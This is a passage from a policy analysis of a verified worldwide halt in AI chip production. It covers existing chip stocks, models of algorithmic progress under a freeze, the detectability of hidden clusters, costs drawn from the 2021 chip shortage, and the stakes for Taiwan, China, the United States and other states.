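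States have accepted more than this at sensitive sites. American and Russian monitors photographed the control rooms of each other's plutonium reactors. Baker notes that the two countries also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Those reactors were obsolete, but a recently closed fab could contain the world's most advanced production process. Its owner would probably resist cameras and photographs most strongly in the first few years, when a restart would also be quickest.

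## What a verified shutdown would buy and cost

Governments would have little reason to accept seals, cameras and idle machines unless a halt in chip production delayed dangerous AI long enough to matter. A halt would stop new chips from reaching data centres, but the chips already there would keep running, and researchers could keep finding ways to do more with them. Nobody has halted AI chip production before, so the estimates of delay come from simple models. The evidence on costs comes mostly from company accounts and the chip shortage of 2021.

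### The chips that would keep running

*How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If fabs stopped producing chips, the existing stock could fill between 200 and 2,000 clusters of that size at once. Running a finished model takes only a few chips.

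The existing stock of chips would wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it recorded 148 faulty processors and 72 memory failures in 54 days. That is about 9 percent of the chips a year, although many of the faulty ones probably worked again after a repair or reset. If owners permanently lost 9 percent a year, they would still have about 40 percent of their chips after ten years.

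Without a halt, the stock of chips would grow quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power will rise tenfold within two years. This is close to the growth Epoch estimated in January 2026, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about elevenfold every two years. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, found that a shortage of skilled people would probably keep cumulative computing below 10³⁶ operations by 2034. That limit is about 500,000 times the roughly 2 × 10³⁰ operations that all 20.2 million chips would perform in eight years if they worked like H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed.

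A halt in chip production would now slow AI companies sooner than it would have a few years ago. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that electricity for data centres was the most common limit on expansion in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production is becoming the tightest limit in 2026. After a halt, companies short of chips would have no spares to install, whereas companies short of electricity might have had some.

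### Ninetyfold growth or ninefold

A common way to combine chips and algorithms is to multiply them:

effective computing power = computing power of the chips × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose that the stock of chips grows tenfold in two years and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective computing power then grows 10 × 3 × 3 = 90-fold. If chip production stops, it grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and Barnett gives a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table uses both ends of that range and a value in between.

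| Algorithmic progress a year | Growth in two years, chips growing | Growth in two years, chips frozen | Extra time the frozen world needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 90-fold | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 36,000-fold | 3,600-fold | 7 months |

The freeze always removes a factor of ten, but faster algorithmic progress makes up for it sooner. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a freeze roughly halves the speed of progress, while at 60-fold a year it slows progress by only about a fifth.

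A freeze would have to begin early to cause a long delay. If it halves the speed of progress, an AI system that was five years away becomes about ten years away. To delay a system by 20 years, the freeze would have to begin when the system was still about 19 years away.

The calculation leaves out chip failures and assumes that companies keep using the same share of their chips for research. A company that used a fifth of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers could make a one-time switch that gave researchers five times as many. The calculation also treats effective computing power as a measure of danger, although nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need. Most importantly, it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if researchers stopped getting new chips.

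### If research itself needs chips

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and large experiments need many chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model around this point. They assume that

yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of today's algorithms, E is the computing power used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ ÷ β times that rate. Halving the growth of computing power then also halves the growth of AI capability.

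The model measures capability by the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows after about 2028, the model predicts that systems able to do month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems have to succeed in 80 percent of attempts, the delay is seven years.

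A complete freeze is more extreme than anything they forecast, but we can apply their equation to it. If λ and β are both 1, which fits a world where chips and algorithms have each been improving about threefold a year, freezing E makes algorithmic efficiency grow by a fixed amount each year instead of multiplying. Algorithms would be about 3.2 times as efficient after two years instead of 9 times, and about 12 times as efficient after ten years instead of 59,000 times. Reaching the 90-fold growth in the first row of the table would take about 80 years, and would never happen if chips were also failing at 9 percent a year.

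So the same freeze gains about two years under one assumption and most of a century under the other, and the evidence does not settle which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same but the amount of computing power differs. Time horizon rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between computing power and capability when algorithms stay the same, but it does not test whether better algorithms require more computing power, which is the assumption that matters most for a freeze.

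The model also assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The main version of the model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms rapidly without extra chips. If AI systems could do that with existing chips, closing the fabs would gain much less time.

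### The claim that a halt could last for decades

Barnett and colleagues write that controls on existing chips and on research "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". This holds only if the chips needed for dangerous AI do not exist yet, progress depends on having more chips, and the shutdown covers every country able to make them. The first condition gets harder to meet with time because, at the growth rate they cite, the stock of existing chips more than triples each year before a shutdown.

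Some of the same people have since been less optimistic. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting only chips or only algorithms would let AI improve through the other. They also point out that algorithms sometimes improve in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

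Closing fabs alone could therefore cause a delay of decades, but only if it starts early and research depends on a growing supply of chips. Such a delay is much more plausible if research is limited as well. Limits on research would be harder to verify than a fab closure. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which would be easier because few people have the right skills. They estimate the number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

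### Whether the existing stock is already enough

The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if dangerous AI is close, controls on chip production will come too late. Its author later added that readers' comments should change part of the conclusion, and that export controls on chips probably would matter. The figures above give some support to the post's original argument. At 40 percent of its rated speed, the existing stock of chips could carry out about 250,000 training runs a year of 10²⁴ operations each, the size that Scher and colleagues would prohibit.

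In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence. In the online discussion of the scenario, one reader warned that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source.

Closing every fab in the world after someone had trained a dangerous model would not stop people from running it on chips they already owned. A model's weights are the numbers that define it, and Barnett notes that those of the largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

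Supporters of a halt can reply that governments could also monitor existing data centres, which would be easier if the number of data centres stopped growing. But the plan would then be much less simple, because inspectors would have to verify what millions of chips were doing.

### A surge after the halt

If researchers kept improving algorithms during a halt, AI capabilities could jump when it ended. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years each chip would do the work of 243 chips at the start. Companies would then rush to reopen fabs and train much larger models, leaving little time to study how those models behaved. The shutdown might also end suddenly. Several participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* expected any such agreement to break down eventually and the race to resume.

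A long shutdown also makes cheating more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be far behind the leaders if the world kept building data centres, but it might be close to the lead after ten years without new chips.

Three replies weaken this objection but don't remove it. Experiments need chips, so algorithms might improve much less than 243-fold. A shutdown that removed machines would make the recovery gradual, because fabs would take a year or more to restart. And the years gained would still be useful if researchers used them to work on making AI safe. AI Futures Project recommends a slower, supervised build-up rather than a shutdown, but one of the scenario's authors wrote that the shutdown option "might even be better".

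### States outside the agreement

A halt by a few states would also let others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, another country might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates concern AI developers who can still buy chips. If no new chips were on sale, a country outside the agreement would also have to build an advanced fab, equip it and learn to run it.

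As existing chips failed, the price of the rest would rise, and so would the incentive to make new ones, since even mediocre AI chips would find eager buyers. Barnett observes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, which suggests that a newcomer with no help would need a long time. Second-hand lithography machines and unemployed engineers from closed fabs could speed this up, so work programmes for engineers and controls on machines would have to last as long as the halt.

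### Hidden chips and hidden fabs

An AI agreement has to keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, July 2026) argues that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips.

Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

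The next table combines their description of how each size of cluster looks from outside with the progress rates used above. The last two columns show how long it would take for a training run that now needs 100,000 chips to fit on the smaller cluster.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What an observer might see | Years at 3-fold progress | Years at 60-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre | 0 | 0 |
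| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6.3 | 1.7 |

These sizes assume that owners don't try to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tried to conceal it. They acknowledge that their limit of about 10,000 chips for an unconcealed site rests on a single analysis, Clymer's small test of satellite images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

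Their argument is partly a reason not to rely on fab closures, since closing fabs doesn't uncover hidden chips. But it also shows a clear benefit of closing them, because the hidden stock could no longer grow. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes the alternative of letting production continue while auditors in chip factories and data centres track where the chips go. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in audited sites. The other 1.5 percent would be about 17,000 of the chips attributed to China today, or 170,000 if China's stock grew tenfold and the percentage stayed the same. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

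Barnett also thinks that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding old ones. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is. A chip industry that spread to many countries would be difficult to concentrate again, and algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to undo. He therefore wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, search for existing stocks of chips now, and encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them. These measures don't require a shutdown, but they would make a later one easier to verify. If a shutdown turned out to be unnecessary, they would have cost much less than carrying one out.

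### What the 2021 shortage cost

The best evidence on the cost of losing chips comes from 2021, when carmakers that had cancelled orders early in the pandemic found that other customers had taken their places. That September, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would lead the car industry to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lose $210 billion in revenue. That is about $27,000 for each car not built, often for lack of chips that cost a few dollars. Used-car prices in the United States rose 37 percent in the year to December 2021. The White House quoted an estimate that the shortage had cut a full percentage point from American economic growth, which would be over $200 billion.

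A US Commerce Department survey published in January 2022 found the worst shortages in simple controllers and analogue chips, mostly old designs made with processes of 40 nanometres and above. Buyers' typical stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' supply. An agreement that closed only the most advanced fabs would not close the fabs that make these chips.

During the 2021 chip shortage, the industry's sales grew by 26 percent, but demand grew even faster and many buyers went short. A closure would remove capacity. It would also push phone and computer makers to redesign their products for older processes, and they would then compete with carmakers and hospitals for the same production lines. Makers of medical equipment would be in a weak position because they buy only about 1 percent of the world's chips. In 2022 ResMed, which makes breathing machines for people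 with sleep apnoea, could not get enough wireless chips and had to sell a version of its machine without one.

### Closing fabs, stopping AI chips or monitoring them

TSMC's accounts allow a rough comparison of the revenue each plan would put at risk. The company's revenue was about $122 billion in 2025. Its advanced processes, those of seven nanometres and below, brought in roughly $80 billion to $90 billion, and AI processors for data centres brought in a little over $20 billion. Stopping only the AI chips would therefore put about a quarter as much revenue at risk as closing all the advanced lines. The loss might be smaller still, because TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to other customers.

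Monitoring fabs is far cheaper than shutting them down. The IAEA spends very roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear inspections, and Baker expects inspections of AI chips to cost less than ten times as much. Even ten times as much, €1.5 billion a year, would be under a tenth of TSMC's revenue from AI chips, though this doesn't count the harm to chipmakers if inspectors learn their trade secrets.

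| | Close all advanced fabs | Stop only AI chips | Keep making AI chips under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and computers | Most new models need slower chips, and prices rise sharply | Memory probably becomes cheaper | Little change |
| Cars | Driver-assistance computers run short, then perhaps simpler chips too | Development of self-driving slows | Little change |
| Medicine | Some scanners need redesign, and equipment makers compete for older chips | Research that uses AI grows more slowly | Little change |
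| TSMC's yearly revenue at risk (2025 figures) | $80–90 billion | Just over $20 billion | Little |
| Chips added to the world's stock | None | None, if inspections work | As many as the agreement allows |

The estimate that memory would become cheaper follows from HBM using the same kind of wafers as ordinary computer memory. In 2026, demand for AI chips had made both kinds of memory scarce. A ban on AI chips would free wafers for memory in phones and laptops, which might make some consumers better off, at least until they missed the AI services that new chips would have provided.

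The larger cost of stopping AI chip production would fall on the companies that planned to use the chips. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, most of it for AI. That is over 2 percent of American economic output, although some of the money goes abroad. If most of this spending stopped within a few months, the shock could be larger than the one in 2021. Investors who bought shares expecting continued growth would also lose money. The effect would fade as people and capital moved to other work, but there might be a recession first.

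Closing all advanced fabs would be simpler to verify and would leave no working lines that a cheating state could switch to AI chips, but it would impose a large cost on consumers. Stopping only AI chip production would cost much less, but inspectors would have to judge from dies and masks whether working fabs were making AI chips. It is the better option only if those inspections are reliable.

### Which states would pay

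Taiwan would have the most to lose. Chips make up more than a third of its exports, and many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on TSMC helps to deter a Chinese invasion. Taiwan would lose income and perhaps protection by closing TSMC's fabs, so its government would probably demand a security guarantee as well as money. South Korea earned about a fifth of its export income from chips in 2024, much of it from memory chips. The Netherlands and Japan would lose sales of chipmaking machines and materials. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, none of these four would have an initial seat on the executive council.

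Compensation might be affordable if the shutdown covered only AI chips. Replacing all of TSMC's 2025 revenue from AI processors would cost about 3 percent of what the five American companies plan to spend on equipment and buildings this year. Replacing the income from every advanced production line in Taiwan and South Korea every year would be much harder.

The United States would lose the most in AI itself. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the downsides of their plan, along with forgone benefits, leaks of sensitive information and damage to financial markets. A halt would partly compensate the American companies that already own most of the chips by making those chips scarcer and more valuable. Other countries might see this arrangement as a cartel.

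China's interests are less clear. Epoch attributes about 6 percent of the world's stock to China, so a freeze would lock in a large disadvantage. But Fedasiuk and Torres put China's production at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led industry. If both sides kept building, and China could neither import nor rent many chips, its share would shrink further. A freeze would then be better for China than continued building, unless Chinese leaders expected to catch up soon.

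In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one contributor argues that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want an agreement. If China caught up, its interest in a deal would weaken and the United States' would grow. The best time for a deal may therefore be when both governments are unsure who will win, although each would then also be tempted to wait and see.

Countries without advanced fabs or many AI chips would face higher electronics prices and lose the chance to build their own AI industries. Scher and colleagues propose offering them security and access to AI systems for permitted uses, and putting economic pressure on those that still refuse. The offer of access would be worth more if chip production continued, because a shutdown would leave fewer chips to share and existing owners would have to give some up.

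How someone weighs these losses depends mainly on how dangerous they think AI is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and a recession and slower phones are minor compared with a risk of that size. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller, and who expects AI to speed up medical research, would think a halt leads to more deaths. Both positions are consistent, and a better estimate of the economic cost would not resolve the disagreement.

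Governments can take the easier steps without resolving that dispute. Scher and colleagues propose starting with exchanges of information and building up to a full agreement in stages, much as earlier arms control developed. Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to allow intrusive inspections today, but points out that Washington and Moscow accepted them at nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. They did so because each feared the other's weapons. An agreement on fabs would probably require both governments to fear the technology itself, including the version they were building themselves.
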